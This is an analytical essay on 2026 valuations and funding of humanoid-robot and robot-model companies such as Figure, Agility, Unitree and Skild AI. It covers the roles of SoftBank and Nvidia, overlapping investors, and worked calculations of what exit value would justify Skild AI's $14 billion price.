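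The loss would be greater if Figure had issued shares to employees in the meantime. Koetsier reports that the company has doubled its team, so it probably did issue some. With 3% more shares, the price per share would fall by about 5%.

Investors call a sale at a lower share price a *down round*. Figure's might not quite qualify, because "about $38 billion" is a rounded number from one anonymous source. But even an unchanged price would mean that Figure's earlier investors had paid in advance for a lot of progress. The companies that make robot models saw sharp increases over the same period. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, Skild AI's valuation roughly tripled and Physical Intelligence's doubled.

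Nobody seems to have reported by early December that the deal had closed. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock from that month, still lists Figure's last valuation as $39 billion and mentions no round after the Series C.

Figure may have received new money. In early November it said it had more than $2 billion in cash. Two months earlier, Koetsier (2026), in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*, had put the total it had raised at $1.9 billion. Figure has spent four years designing robots and has built a factory, so it should have less cash than it raised. The extra could be the first part of a new round, a loan or advance payments from customers, or the $1.9 billion could be too low. In any of these cases, the price of a new share is still unknown.

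Figure's agreement with Nscale, a London cloud company, covers an initial $3.5 billion of computing, which is more than Figure's reported cash. The companies intend to expand the agreement beyond $6 billion, with up to 100,000 Nvidia chips from the second half of 2027. Figure therefore has to pay for a large model as well as the robot's body.

### What Figure's robots have done

Figure has built more than 1,000 of its current robot, Figure 03, and says the latest ones cost 90% less than the previous model. Adcock says its factory could make about 40,000 a year at full rate. But he said in November that "well over a thousand" robots were on Figure's campus. Unless that number includes many older machines, most of the robots Figure has built were still there.

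Figure's best-known customer is BMW. The two companies announced in January 2024 that Figure's robots would work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and the agreement helped make Figure's reputation just before it raised the $675 million. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported differences between what Adcock had publicised that February and what BMW said was happening at the plant. BMW declined to comment on the differences and referred questions to Adcock. Neither he nor Figure's representatives answered.

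By June 2026 Figure 03 was in use at the same plant. It sorts parts into carts in the order the assembly line needs them, and automated vehicles take the carts to the line, according to Сергеев (2026), in *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов*. This work is useful and harder than moving identical boxes, because the robot has to pick the right part each time. However, eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes BMW as expanding its *testing* of humanoids, at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany, which is still short of a large commercial order two and a half years after the agreement.

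Figure also hopes to put robots in homes, and it has published a more informative test result than most of its rivals. In September 2026 it reported that its model Helix 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes around San Francisco that were not in its training data. Skild AI's 66% on unseen tasks is a success rate per step. If Figure counted whole chores, its 56% could be the stronger result, depending on how long the chores were. Both companies ran their own tests. Adcock said in November that he hoped a robot would do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he would not promise it.

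*Modern Robotics & A.I.* also quotes an October *Forbes* profile, which argued that Figure's robots still fell far short of what Adcock predicted for them. Safety concerns could also delay home sales. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has decided the case.

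### Agility's accounts

Agility has disclosed more of its finances than any private humanoid company has to, because it listed on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026. It listed by merging with a *special purpose acquisition company* (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a business to merge with. ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026) reported the plan in June.

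The $2.5 billion is a pre-money valuation that Agility and the SPAC negotiated, so it isn't a market price either. SPAC shareholders can ask for their money back before a merger, and most did in this case. The SPAC had about $424 million in June but only $164 million when the deal closed, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). This is only weak evidence that investors found the price too high, because many funds redeem SPAC shares routinely, whatever they think of the target. Agility raised about $465 million in total, made up of the SPAC's $164 million, $201 million from a group led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and $100 million from a separate round, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026).

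Agility's revenue was $1.78 million in 2025, which makes the agreed valuation about 1,400 times revenue, ten times Skild AI's multiple. Nearly two-thirds of the revenue came from *related parties*, companies with another connection to Agility, such as a shareholding, and sales to everyone else were $650,000. *美国版宇树，亏麻了* (易, 2026) reports that revenue fell to $174,000 in the first half of 2026, down about 72% from a year earlier. The net loss for the half-year was $362 million, but much of that was the accounting cost of paying people in shares. Operations used $86 million in cash over the same six months. At that rate, the new money would last about two years and eight months, or less once Agility starts building robots in quantity.

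The valuation makes more sense if one counts an order for Digit 5. Deutscher (2026), in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*, gives the orders as more than $300 million, and 易 adds that this is a single customer leasing 1,000 robots for three years. The amount fits Agility's planned prices:

1,000 robots × ($8,500 × 36 months + $25,000) = $331 million

With all 1,000 robots at work, Agility would receive about $102 million a year, almost exactly Skild AI's run-rate in September. The $2.5 billion valuation would then be about 25 times revenue. But Agility doesn't plan to deliver the first Digit 5 robots until the first half of 2027, and the order depends on the robots meeting agreed specifications. As the customer puts the robots to work, it also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares. The warrants are in effect a discount that Agility's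 other shareholders pay for.

### Is a humanoid cheaper than a worker?

Agility's finance chief compared the hourly costs of a Digit robot and a warehouse worker at an investor event in October. At $102,000 a year, a Digit that works 20 hours a day, every day, costs about $14 an hour. A warehouse worker costs about $30.50, including benefits and taxes. The robot is therefore cheaper if it works at least 46% as fast as the person.

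TMTPost (钛媒体) doubts that it does. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, Digit robots moved 100,000 totes in about 17 months, or 196 a day. TMTPost estimates that a skilled worker moves dozens an hour, so the site's robots together moved about as many totes a day as one person does in a shift. If a robot worked at a fifth of a person's speed, each tote would cost 2.3 times as much to move as it would with a human worker.

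The comparison is a little unfair to Agility. The average includes weekends and the first months of the installation, and the robots may often have been waiting for totes. The comparison also uses the output of the older Digit 4 but the price of Digit 5. But the site may have used several robots, which would make the output of each one even lower.

The 20-hour day matters as much as speed. In a warehouse that runs one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year, the same lease costs $51 an hour, so Digit would be too expensive even if it were as fast as a person. Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours for customers by November 2026, equivalent to nine robots working 20 hours a day for a year. That is a lot for a humanoid maker, but it provides very little evidence about the costs of a fleet of 1,000.

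The shares fell as low as $8.40 on their first day of trading, below the merger price of $10, then closed at $11.51. They had fallen sharply by 24 November, according to *Agility Robotics* (2026), an article on the German financial site Finanzen.net, while the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that they could rise by about 160%. Such large disagreement is normal when almost all of a company's revenue is in the future. Private valuations don't show it because they reflect only the views of investors who agreed to the price.

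### Unitree: a profitable maker of bodies

Unitree, whose walking robots Skild AI used in its LocoFormer experiments, is a better guide to what companies earn from robot bodies. It has had to publish its results since it listed in Shanghai in August 2026. In the first nine months of the year, it had revenue of 1.82 billion yuan, about $271 million at October's exchange rate, and a net profit of about $58 million. Its third-quarter revenue alone was $99 million, roughly equal to Skild AI's annualized revenue run-rate in September.

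Unitree's third-quarter revenue works out to about $396 million a year. At Skild AI's multiple of 140 times revenue, Unitree would be worth $55 billion. It would need a multiple of 98 to match Figure's $39 billion valuation and a multiple of 35 to match Skild AI's $14 billion.

Unitree's net profit for the nine months rose 271%, but excluding one-off items it fell 19%. This implies that one-off costs had cut the 2025 profit to about a quarter of its underlying level. Underlying profit fell from about 37% of revenue to 19%. Research spending almost tripled, and the increase was about twice as large as the fall in underlying profit, so Unitree is mostly giving up profit to develop new products. That could still worry shareholders, because a hardware company with plenty of sales now has to spend more to keep up.

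Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 for 868 million yuan, an average of about $25,000 each. In the first nine months of that year, research and education accounted for 74% of its humanoid revenue, and industrial uses for only 9%. Some of Unitree's customers are using investors' money to try to build robot models, so its sales may depend on the same funding boom that raised Skild AI's valuation.

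UBTech, a Chinese company listed in Hong Kong since 2023, sells more to industry and loses money. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, down from about 1,034 in the previous six months, so demand isn't yet rising steadily. Revenue per robot, including related services, was about $95,000, nearly four times Unitree's average. UBTech's total revenue doubled to about $189 million, but it lost about $51 million. Customising robots for each factory is expensive, and Skild AI hopes a general model will reduce that cost.

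Figure doesn't publish its revenue, but it would need about $279 million a year to match Skild AI's ratio of valuation to revenue. It could earn that by leasing around 2,700 robots at Agility's planned rent, or by selling around 11,000 a year at Unitree's average price. Both numbers are well within the capacity Adcock gives for the factory, but far more than Figure has built.

### Bodies or models?

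Humanoid, a British competitor, raised $152 million in July at a $1.35 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*, 2026). If that valuation includes the new cash, the investors received about 11% of the company. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, may become Figure's most important rival, but it has no separate market price because Tesla's share price also covers its cars and other businesses.

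| Company | Latest negotiated valuation | Revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | $39 billion (September 2025) | not published | — | more than 1,000 Figure 03s built |
| Skild AI | $14 billion (January 2026) | $100 million run-rate | 140 | software on "hundreds" |
| Physical Intelligence | about $11.5 billion (May 2026) | reportedly none | — | other companies' robots |
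| Agility Robotics | $2.5 billion before new cash (agreed June 2026) | $1.8 million in 2025 | 1,400 | 1,000 on order |
| Humanoid | $1.35 billion (July 2026) | — | — | — |
| Unitree | publicly traded | $396 million run-rate | — | 5,215 humanoids sold in 2025 |
| UBTech | publicly traded | $189 million in half a year | — | 921 full-size humanoids sold in half a year |

Figure, which makes both robots and models, has the highest valuation. Among the other companies, investors value model developers much more highly than robot makers. Skild AI and Physical Intelligence are together valued at about $25.5 billion, more than six times the combined valuation of the robot makers Agility and Humanoid, although Agility's robots have been working in warehouses since before Skild AI showed its model to the public.

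Investors are probably paying a high price for Figure's model too. Adcock told employees in November that the company's newest model might be "baby AGI", an early form of general intelligence for robots, and Figure's largest known commitment is for computing. Investors valued Figure at about 15 times as much as Agility, which also has a humanoid, a factory and well-known customers. That gap would be hard to explain if they were paying mainly for a well-made body.

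Cheaper robot hardware can also make a robot foundation model more valuable. If a robot saves a factory $60,000 a year and costs $50,000 a year to own and maintain, at most $10,000 is left to pay for software. If the robot costs $20,000 a year, up to $40,000 is left. So Unitree's $25,000 humanoids, which threaten Figure and Agility, could greatly benefit Skild AI.

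## Who is supplying the money, and why?

Investors put more than twice as much money into robotics companies in the first nine months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Skild AI's best-known investors have reasons to buy its shares besides reselling them at a profit. SoftBank has agreed to buy a maker of robot arms that could run Skild AI's software, and Nvidia sells the computers that Skild AI uses to train and run its model.

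### How large is the boom?

F-Prime Capital, a venture capital firm, put robotics investment at $8.5 billion in 2023, $19.9 billion in 2024 and $22.1 billion in 2025. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had already reached $50.7 billion by the end of September, and that F-Prime expected it to reach $60.7 billion by December.

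PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* gives $27.6 billion across 1,009 deals for 2025, a quarter more than F-Prime's figure. F-Prime used PitchBook's data along with its own analysis, so the two firms probably define robotics differently. Keay (2026), in *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, gives a higher total, about $35 billion, which includes biotech and health-care robots. It seems to include self-driving cars too, because Keay (2025) mentions a $5.6 billion round by the robotaxi company Waymo as an example of rounds that skew the figures.

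Crunchbase, another database, has a much narrower count and recorded just over $6 billion in roughly the first seven months of 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Robotics Startup Funding Rises* (2025). Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* gives Crunchbase's figures for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | $19.9 billion | $22.1 billion | $50.7 billion by the end of September |
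| PitchBook | — | $27.6 billion | — |
| Keay | — | about $35 billion | — |
| Crunchbase (third quarter only) | — | $4.3 billion | $9.9 billion |

The levels are too far apart to mix, but both counts that reach 2026 show funding more than doubling.

Most of the $50.7 billion in F-Prime's 2026 total went into a handful of very large rounds. Three developers of robot foundation models, Skild AI, Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI, together raised $2.85 billion between January and September, less than 6% of that total. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026) reports that NEURA Robotics, a German robot maker, raised $1.4 billion in June. Including that round brings the share to about 8%. The largest rounds must therefore have gone to other kinds of company, most likely makers of self-driving vehicles.

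Funding for construction robots is similarly concentrated, on a smaller scale. Crunchbase counted about $1.6 billion in 2026 through late October, four times the total for all of 2025, although the number of rounds rose only from 28 to 30. The average round grew from about $14 million to $53 million. Bedrock Robotics raised $870 million in two rounds, more than half of the 2026 total.

About 75 robotics *unicorns* (private companies valued at $1 billion or more) raised money in the past three years, and 45 of them first reached that valuation in 2026.

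### SoftBank and ABB's robots

SoftBank led Skild AI's last two funding rounds. Between those rounds, in October 2025, it agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering group, for $5.375 billion. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025) lists robots, chips, data centres and energy as the four areas in which the company is investing to reach "artificial super intelligence". It includes Skild AI among SoftBank's existing investments whose technology would complement ABB's robots.

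SoftBank accepted a much higher price relative to revenue for Skild AI than for ABB's robotics business. The ABB business had revenue of $2.28 billion in 2024, an operating profit of $277 million and about 7,000 employees. SoftBank agreed to buy it for 2.4 times that revenue. Three months later, SoftBank led a round that valued Skild AI, which had revenue of about $30 million, at 2.6 times the price of the ABB business.

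Growth explains at least part of the difference. The ABB unit's revenue fell 7% in 2024, close to its 2022 level. SoftBank wrote that it could "reignite" growth by investing in AI, and investing in a robot model is one way to try.

A general model could help ABB sell robot arms for work that is too varied to program one movement at a time. It could also attract smaller businesses that can't afford to hire a specialist whenever a product changes. Marc Segura, the head of ABB Robotics, said Skild AI's model would help customers automate more quickly and handle more complex jobs.

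Skild AI needs robots in service. Its *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026) calls this a "catch-22" because robots need data to improve, but customers will only install robots that are already capable. An established manufacturer has salespeople, repair staff and existing customers. Pathak told Reuters that partners with hundreds of thousands of robots in use offer "a path to extreme scalability" (quoted in Sriram, 2026, *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*).

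That number overstates the data Skild AI could get soon. An arm that has spent years welding the same joint may have no camera or suitable computer, and its recordings would repeat one movement thousands of times. Its owner would also have to agree to share the recordings. New arms sold with Skild AI's software installed are a more realistic source of data.

SoftBank could still gain a lot from a modest increase in the ABB unit's sales. If Skild AI's model raised those sales by 10%, and profit margins and the price investors pay per dollar of profit stayed the same, the unit would be worth about $540 million more. An investor that owned both companies could therefore pay more for Skild AI's shares than they would be worth to an investor that owned only Skild AI's shares.

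Skild AI and ABB Robotics can work together without SoftBank owning both. They announced their partnership in March 2026, while ABB still owned the robotics business, and Skild AI made a similar agreement with Universal Robots, which SoftBank isn't buying. Ownership would let SoftBank push ABB Robotics to adopt Skild AI's software faster, or to sell robot arms cheaply to collect more data. It could also hurt Skild AI, which wants to supply every robot maker, because ABB Robotics' competitors might hesitate to share data with a company so closely tied to ABB Robotics' owner.

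SoftBank expected to complete its purchase of ABB's robotics business in mid-to-late 2026. But on 4 November, a Chinese office that reviews foreign investments for security risks told SoftBank that it had prohibited the acquisition in China, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). SoftBank and ABB said discussions were continuing but didn't explain what would happen to the rest of the deal or give a new timetable. EconoTimes also cites a Financial Times report that China planned to block the whole sale. As of early December, nobody seems to have reported that the sale had closed.

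China is the world's largest market for industrial robots, so a purchase without the Chinese business would give SoftBank fewer customers and probably less data. Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises SoftBank on US$1.8 Billion Equiv. Senior Term Loan Financing* (2026) describes loans that SoftBank had already arranged for about a third of the purchase price.

### Nvidia: investor, supplier and customer

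Nvidia supplies much of the technology Skild AI depends on. Skild AI says it trains its model in Nvidia's simulators, generates extra training data with Nvidia's Cosmos models and runs the finished model on Nvidia's Jetson computers. The simulation software is open, so Nvidia stands to earn money mainly from the hardware.

Many of Skild AI's partners and competitors build on Nvidia's platform. Nvidia (2026) lists ABB Robotics, Universal Robots, Figure and Agility among them, along with the large robot makers Fanuc, Kuka and Yaskawa. Nvidia can therefore profit from a robotics boom whichever of these companies does best, if robots need a lot of computing.

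Nvidia also wants robots for its own supply chain. Deepu Talla, who runs its robotics business, told Reuters that the company was building half a trillion dollars' worth of infrastructure in the United States over three to four years, and that for this to happen, factories "need to be more autonomous". The Houston project serves that aim, since Skild AI's software is meant to control the arms assembling Nvidia's server systems.

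Critics call some of Nvidia's investments *circular financing*. Nvidia pays a young company for shares, the company spends the cash on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the sale as revenue. Some of the demand for chips could then disappear if Nvidia stopped investing. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia replied that its investments were small compared with its revenue. It added that the companies it backs raise most of their money from other investors and earn most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

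For Skild AI, the known amounts support Nvidia's reply. Nvidia reportedly contributed $25 million to the Series B, or 5% of a $500 million round. Even if Skild AI spent all of that on Nvidia's products, it would not visibly change Nvidia's revenue. The size of Nvidia's Series C investment is not public. Sriram describes Nvidia and SoftBank as joint leaders of that round, but Skild AI names only SoftBank as the leader and lists Nvidia's venture arm as a participant. The difference matters because the lead investor usually negotiates the price.

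Figure is closer to what the critics describe. It has committed $3.5 billion to Nscale, a cloud company that Nvidia also backs and that plans to use Nvidia chips. Nvidia has discussed investing another $1 billion in Figure, so some of its cash could come back to it through two companies in which it owns shares. But at least $2.5 billion of Figure's commitment would have to come from somewhere else.

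Orders connected to Nvidia, a shareholder, could also make Skild AI look more valuable. At 140 times revenue, a contract worth $5 million a year would correspond to $700 million of valuation. The Houston project can't have added much to the $30 million revenue figure behind the January price, because the companies didn't announce it until March. Investors in a future round would have good reason to ask how much of Skild AI's revenue comes from its own shareholders and their suppliers.

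### Investors that might become customers

Skild AI's blog post names four strategic investors, including Schneider Electric and LG. Schneider Electric makes electrical and automation equipment, so it could use Skild AI's software in its own factories or connect it to the equipment it sells. LG could also use the software in its factories, and its subsidiary LG CNS, already a Skild AI partner, could install robots for other businesses.

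CommonSpirit, which runs hospitals, will probably have to wait longer. Skild AI plans to put robots first in factories and similar places, where conditions are fairly predictable, and to use data from those jobs to prepare them for hospitals and hotels, and eventually homes. As of September 2026, Skild AI had not named most of its customers, and none of the four strategic investors was among the few it had named.

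These companies can also afford to overpay somewhat. LG invested between $5 million and $10 million in the Series B. An investor that overpays by 20% on a $10 million stake wastes less than $2 million, a small cost for an early look at technology that might change how its factories work.

The blog post leaves out Samsung, although SiliconANGLE and Skild AI's press release both name it as an investor in the round. Samsung also invested in the previous round, so the omission is probably an oversight.

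The blog post also lists IQT (In-Q-Tel), a non-profit that invests in technology useful to US intelligence agencies. It may care more about access to robots for inspection and patrols than about the return on its shares.

### The same investors in competing companies

SoftBank and the strategic investors have a particular use for Skild AI. Other investors have backed several competing companies. Jeff Bezos has invested in Skild AI, Physical Intelligence and Figure, while Sequoia has backed Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, the two leading developers of models for other companies' robots. Institutional Investor lists the investment firm Coatue as an earlier investor in Figure.

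| Investor | Skild AI | Physical Intelligence | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | — | Yes |
| Sequoia | Yes | Yes | — |
| Coatue | Yes | — | Yes |
| OpenAI | — | Yes | Yes |

A dash means only that no investment is known. The overlap suggests that these investors are betting that someone will build a valuable general robot model but aren't sure who it will be.

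The arithmetic favours spreading the money. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of becoming worth ten times their present price and are otherwise worth nothing. An investor who puts $30 million into one of them can expect an average of $60 million back, but has an 80% chance of losing everything. Putting $10 million into each gives the same average. If the companies' chances are independent, the risk of losing everything falls to 51%:

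chance that all three fail = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If only one of them can win, it falls further, to 40%. Either way, the investor can buy Skild AI's shares without believing that its model is better than Physical Intelligence's, as long as they think Skild AI has a reasonable chance of winning and the prize is very large.

Bezos and Sequoia back both Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, so the two companies' high valuations partly reflect the same investors' opinions. Each valuation is therefore weaker evidence for the other than it would be if separate groups of investors had decided to pay billions. If the shared investors changed their minds about robotics, all three companies could also suffer at once.

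The argument has limits, because the amounts these investors put into each company are mostly private, and someone who invested $100 million in one and $5 million in another would clearly prefer the first. They also invested at different times and prices. Bezos and Nvidia bought into Figure in 2024, long before its valuation reached $39 billion. SoftBank also owns shares in other robotics companies, but its decision to lead two Skild AI rounds seems to show more specific confidence in Skild.

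### The fall in AI shares

By autumn 2026, stock-market investors were becoming less confident about AI. In October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, about $20 billion less than the figure circulating in the market. The Nasdaq-100, an index with many technology companies, fell 1.4% that day, according to 凤凰网's *软银CDS升至585个基点创2009年以来新高，OpenAI收入放缓成导火索* (2026). Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computers for AI, fell more than 5% and nearly 8% respectively. By early December, the head of the investment firm Fujiwara Capital was describing headwinds across the AI industry.

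SoftBank's troubles had begun earlier. Its shares fell as much as 13% on 14 September, around the time it borrowed $11.87 billion for its investment in OpenAI (Stanciuc, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, 2026). By late October the company had lost half its peak market value (Business Standard, *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow*, 2026). In early December its shares were about 60% below their June high (凤凰网).

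Lenders were worried too. A *credit default swap* works like insurance against a company's failure to repay its debts, and it costs more when investors think that failure is more likely. On 5 December, a swap on SoftBank's debt cost about 585 basis points, or 5.85% of the amount covered per year, up from 432 in October and the highest since 2009.

SoftBank's credit risk rose mainly because OpenAI's revenue was no longer growing as fast as OpenAI had expected. *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SoftBank has invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI and valued its stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September. If the stake lost 10% of its value, SoftBank would have a paper loss of about $10 billion, seven times what all investors together put into Skild AI's Series C.

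SoftBank's problems don't threaten the Series C money, which Skild AI already has, but they could affect the company's next round. SoftBank may find it harder to lead a third time if borrowing is expensive and its OpenAI investment needs more cash. Another investor would then have to set the price, and might offer less. If the ABB purchase collapsed, SoftBank would have more money available, but it would lose one of its reasons for paying a high price for Skild AI.

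Private robotics companies kept raising money in November. On November 10, Path Robotics, which makes AI-controlled robots for manufacturing, announced $300 million at a $2.45 billion valuation. Genesis AI also raised $500 million that month. These rounds show that investors didn't abandon robotics immediately, though they may have agreed on most of the terms weeks earlier.

F-Prime had expected only $9.9 billion of robotics investment in the last three months of 2026, compared with an average of $16.9 billion a quarter over the previous three. The drop may just reflect unusually large rounds earlier in the year, since one or two can change a quarter's total by billions. Physical Intelligence's proposed round will be a more direct test of whether doubts about AI shares have spread to the makers of robot models. Its investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in late October,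 and a final price well below that would be the first clear sign that the doubts have spread.

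## What would have to come true to justify the price?

Suppose Skild AI's investors want an average return of 15% a year for seven years and think the company has a 20% chance of success. For $14 billion to be a fair price, a successful Skild AI would have to be worth about $266 billion in January 2033. If the chance of success is 50%, it would have to be worth about $106 billion. These inputs are illustrative, since the investors haven't published their own assumptions.

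### From $14 billion to $266 billion

An investor who pays $14 million gets 0.1% of Skild AI. To earn 15% a year, the investor needs that stake to be worth $37.2 million in seven years. If the chance of success is one in five and failure pays nothing, success has to pay five times as much, or $186 million. Skild AI will probably sell more shares before then. If those sales shrink the investor's stake by 30%, to 0.07%, the company has to be worth $266 billion for the stake to be worth $186 million.

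The general formula is:

required exit value = V(1 + r)ᵀ ÷ (p(1 − d))

V is today's valuation, r the yearly return investors want, T the number of years, p the chance of success and d the later dilution. The *exit* is the point at which investors can sell, usually because another company buys the start-up or because it lists on a stock exchange. With the numbers above:

14 × 1.15⁷ ÷ (0.2 × 0.7) = $266 billion

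14 × 1.15⁷ ÷ (0.5 × 0.7) = $106 billion

If investors in 2033 valued Skild AI at ten times its annual revenue, the company would need revenue of $26.6 billion in the first case and $10.6 billion in the second. ABB's whole robotics business had revenue of $2.28 billion in 2024. Skild AI's revenue would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year to reach the higher figure, or by 2.1 to reach the lower one, starting from the $100 million run-rate that Popa reported in September 2026.

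If Skild AI charged $30,000 a year for the software on each robot, it would need about 355,000 robots to reach the lower figure and 887,000 to reach the higher one. Its software runs on hundreds today. According to Contrary Research, more than 3.4 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in early 2024, so Skild AI would need the equivalent of 10% to 26% of them. It would need more robots if free models from larger companies pushed its fee down.

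Market forecasts are too unstable to show whether this is realistic. Contrary Research reports that Goldman Sachs expected a humanoid market of $38 billion in 2035, more than six times the bank's 2022 projection. Citigroup expects $7 trillion by 2050.

### One price, many possible beliefs

In the calculation, the chance of success multiplied by the company's value if it succeeds has to equal about $53 billion. Many combinations of chance and value give that result.

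| Chance of success | Required value in 2033 | Revenue at ten times sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,064 billion | $106 billion |
| 10% | $532 billion | $53 billion |
| 20% | $266 billion | $26.6 billion |
| 50% | $106 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 80% | $67 billion | $6.7 billion |

An investor who thinks Skild AI will very probably become a large but ordinary robotics company could pay the same price as one who sees a small chance of a trillion-dollar business, so we can't tell from the price which of them bought the shares.

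In the 20% case, investors who wanted 25% a year instead of 15% would need Skild AI to be worth $477 billion. At 15%, the figure would be $405 billion if success took ten years instead of seven. The choice of multiple affects the required revenue even more. SoftBank agreed to pay 2.4 times revenue for ABB's robotics business, and at that multiple a $266 billion company would need sales of $111 billion. The required revenue therefore depends heavily on whether investors in 2033 see Skild AI as a software company or as a supplier of robots and installation work.

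### Why the headline valuation may be too high

The $14 billion figure is based on valuing every share at the price of the newest preferred shares, even though those preferred shares carry extra rights. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) calculates how much difference such rights make to the valuations of 135 American unicorns.

They first read each company's legal filings to find out what each class of share would receive depending on how well the company did. They then used a model like those traders use to price options to find the company value at which the newest shares, with all their protections, are worth what investors paid for them. The older and ordinary shares are worth less because they lack some or all of those protections.

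Gornall and Strebulaev's main example is Square, a payments company. In October 2014 it sold new shares for $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised that the new investors would be paid ahead of all other shareholders, receiving at least $15.46 a share if somebody bought the company and at least $18.56 if it listed on the stock market. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the company was really worth $2.2 billion. When it listed a year later at $9 a share, the protected investors received extra shares to make up the difference, which left them with about two ordinary shares for each one they had bought.

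On average, the reported valuations were 48% above Gornall and Strebulaev's estimates of fair value. Fourteen were more than twice as high, and by these estimates 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. A reported valuation can even rise while the company loses value. SpaceX's rose 36% in 2008 after it promised new investors twice their money back, although they estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

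If Skild AI's valuation were overstated by the same average percentage, the company would have been worth about $9.5 billion in January. But the terms of its deal are private, and the average may not apply. Square and SpaceX made unusually generous promises, and SpaceX made its promise during a financial crisis. Skild AI raised about $400 million more than reporters had expected, so it may not have needed to offer much.

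Protections also change the exit calculation, because failure might not wipe out the preferred shareholders. If they got all their money back after seven years in the failure case, the required value at a 20% chance of success would fall from $266 billion to $186 billion:

14 × (1.15⁷ − 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7) = $186 billion

A funding round also needs only a few buyers, so the most optimistic ones can set the price. If 50 funds valued Skild AI at between $3 billion and $15 billion, and the five most optimistic could supply $1.4 billion, the company could sell shares at a price the other 45 thought was too high. Investors who think a public company is overpriced can sell their shares or bet against it, but they can rarely do either with a private company.

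*390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026) summarises a *Forbes* investigation, which found that Figure had reserved $1.2 billion of its 2025 round for two little-known venture firms. Neither firm had enough money, so they raised it through investment pools set up just for Figure, one of which accepted investments as small as $100,000. A memo to some of these investors projected $9 billion of annual recurring revenue from 100,000 robots over four years. Yet BMW told *Forbes* that Figure's latest work at its plant had been a test of two or three robots, and that the test had ended. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were six to eight robots and that he thought BMW was paying for them.

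Skild AI's round had a broader base of experienced investors. More than twenty took part, and SoftBank had seen the technology in pilot projects. The price is therefore less likely to be the result of one investor's mistake, although investors who join a round normally accept the price the lead investor negotiated.

### The investors' case

The fullest public arguments for investing in Skild AI date from its Series A in July 2024 and begin with labour. Lightspeed's *Skild is bringing Generative AI to the real world* (2024) cites a forecast that the world could be short of 85.2 million workers by 2030, at a cost of up to $8.5 trillion. Revenue of $26.6 billion would be only 0.3% of that sum, but the forecast covers a general "talent shortage", including jobs that no robot arm could do. The sum works out at about $100,000 per missing worker.

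Contrary Research cites a projection that American manufacturers could have 2.1 million unfilled jobs by 2030. If each robot did the work of three people by working three shifts, 700,000 robots could fill all of them. Skild AI would need 887,000 robots in the 20% case, so it would have to sell some for other work as well. The 355,000 it would need in the 50% case would fill only about half of those jobs.

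Felicis, another Series A investor, points to how little work companies have automated so far. Senkut and Detweiler write in *A Foundation Model for the Physical World* that only 15% of warehouses use any automation and 5% use sophisticated equipment. Those numbers could mean that there is a huge untapped market, or that warehouses are hard to automate or their operators are reluctant to try. Contrary Research lists the second possibility among Skild AI's risks, because many potential customers lack the necessary infrastructure and don't know where to start.

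The next argument is that one model can run many machines. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Skild* describes robotics as a software problem that most people mistake for a hardware problem. It predicts that a model able to do any task on any robot would allow many new types of robot at far lower cost. Lightspeed adds that Skild AI can use relatively cheap machines from other manufacturers. Fortune (2026) reports that Pathak and Zhan, the Sequoia partner who joined Skild AI's board, made a similar argument at a conference in December 2025, calling task-by-task robot programming obsolete.

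This argument has held up fairly well, except in its strongest form. Lightspeed expected robots to work in new places "without the need for retraining or fine-tuning". Two years later, Skild AI still needed three hours of data for a job at the Houston factory, although that may be little enough for most factories.

Finally, investors expect each working robot to produce data that improves all the others. In the January press release, Pathak called a single model for all robot bodies "the fastest way" to start this cycle. A rival that reached customers later would have less data and a worse model, which would help Skild AI keep its prices up. Skild AI hasn't published a measurement of how much customers' data improves its model.

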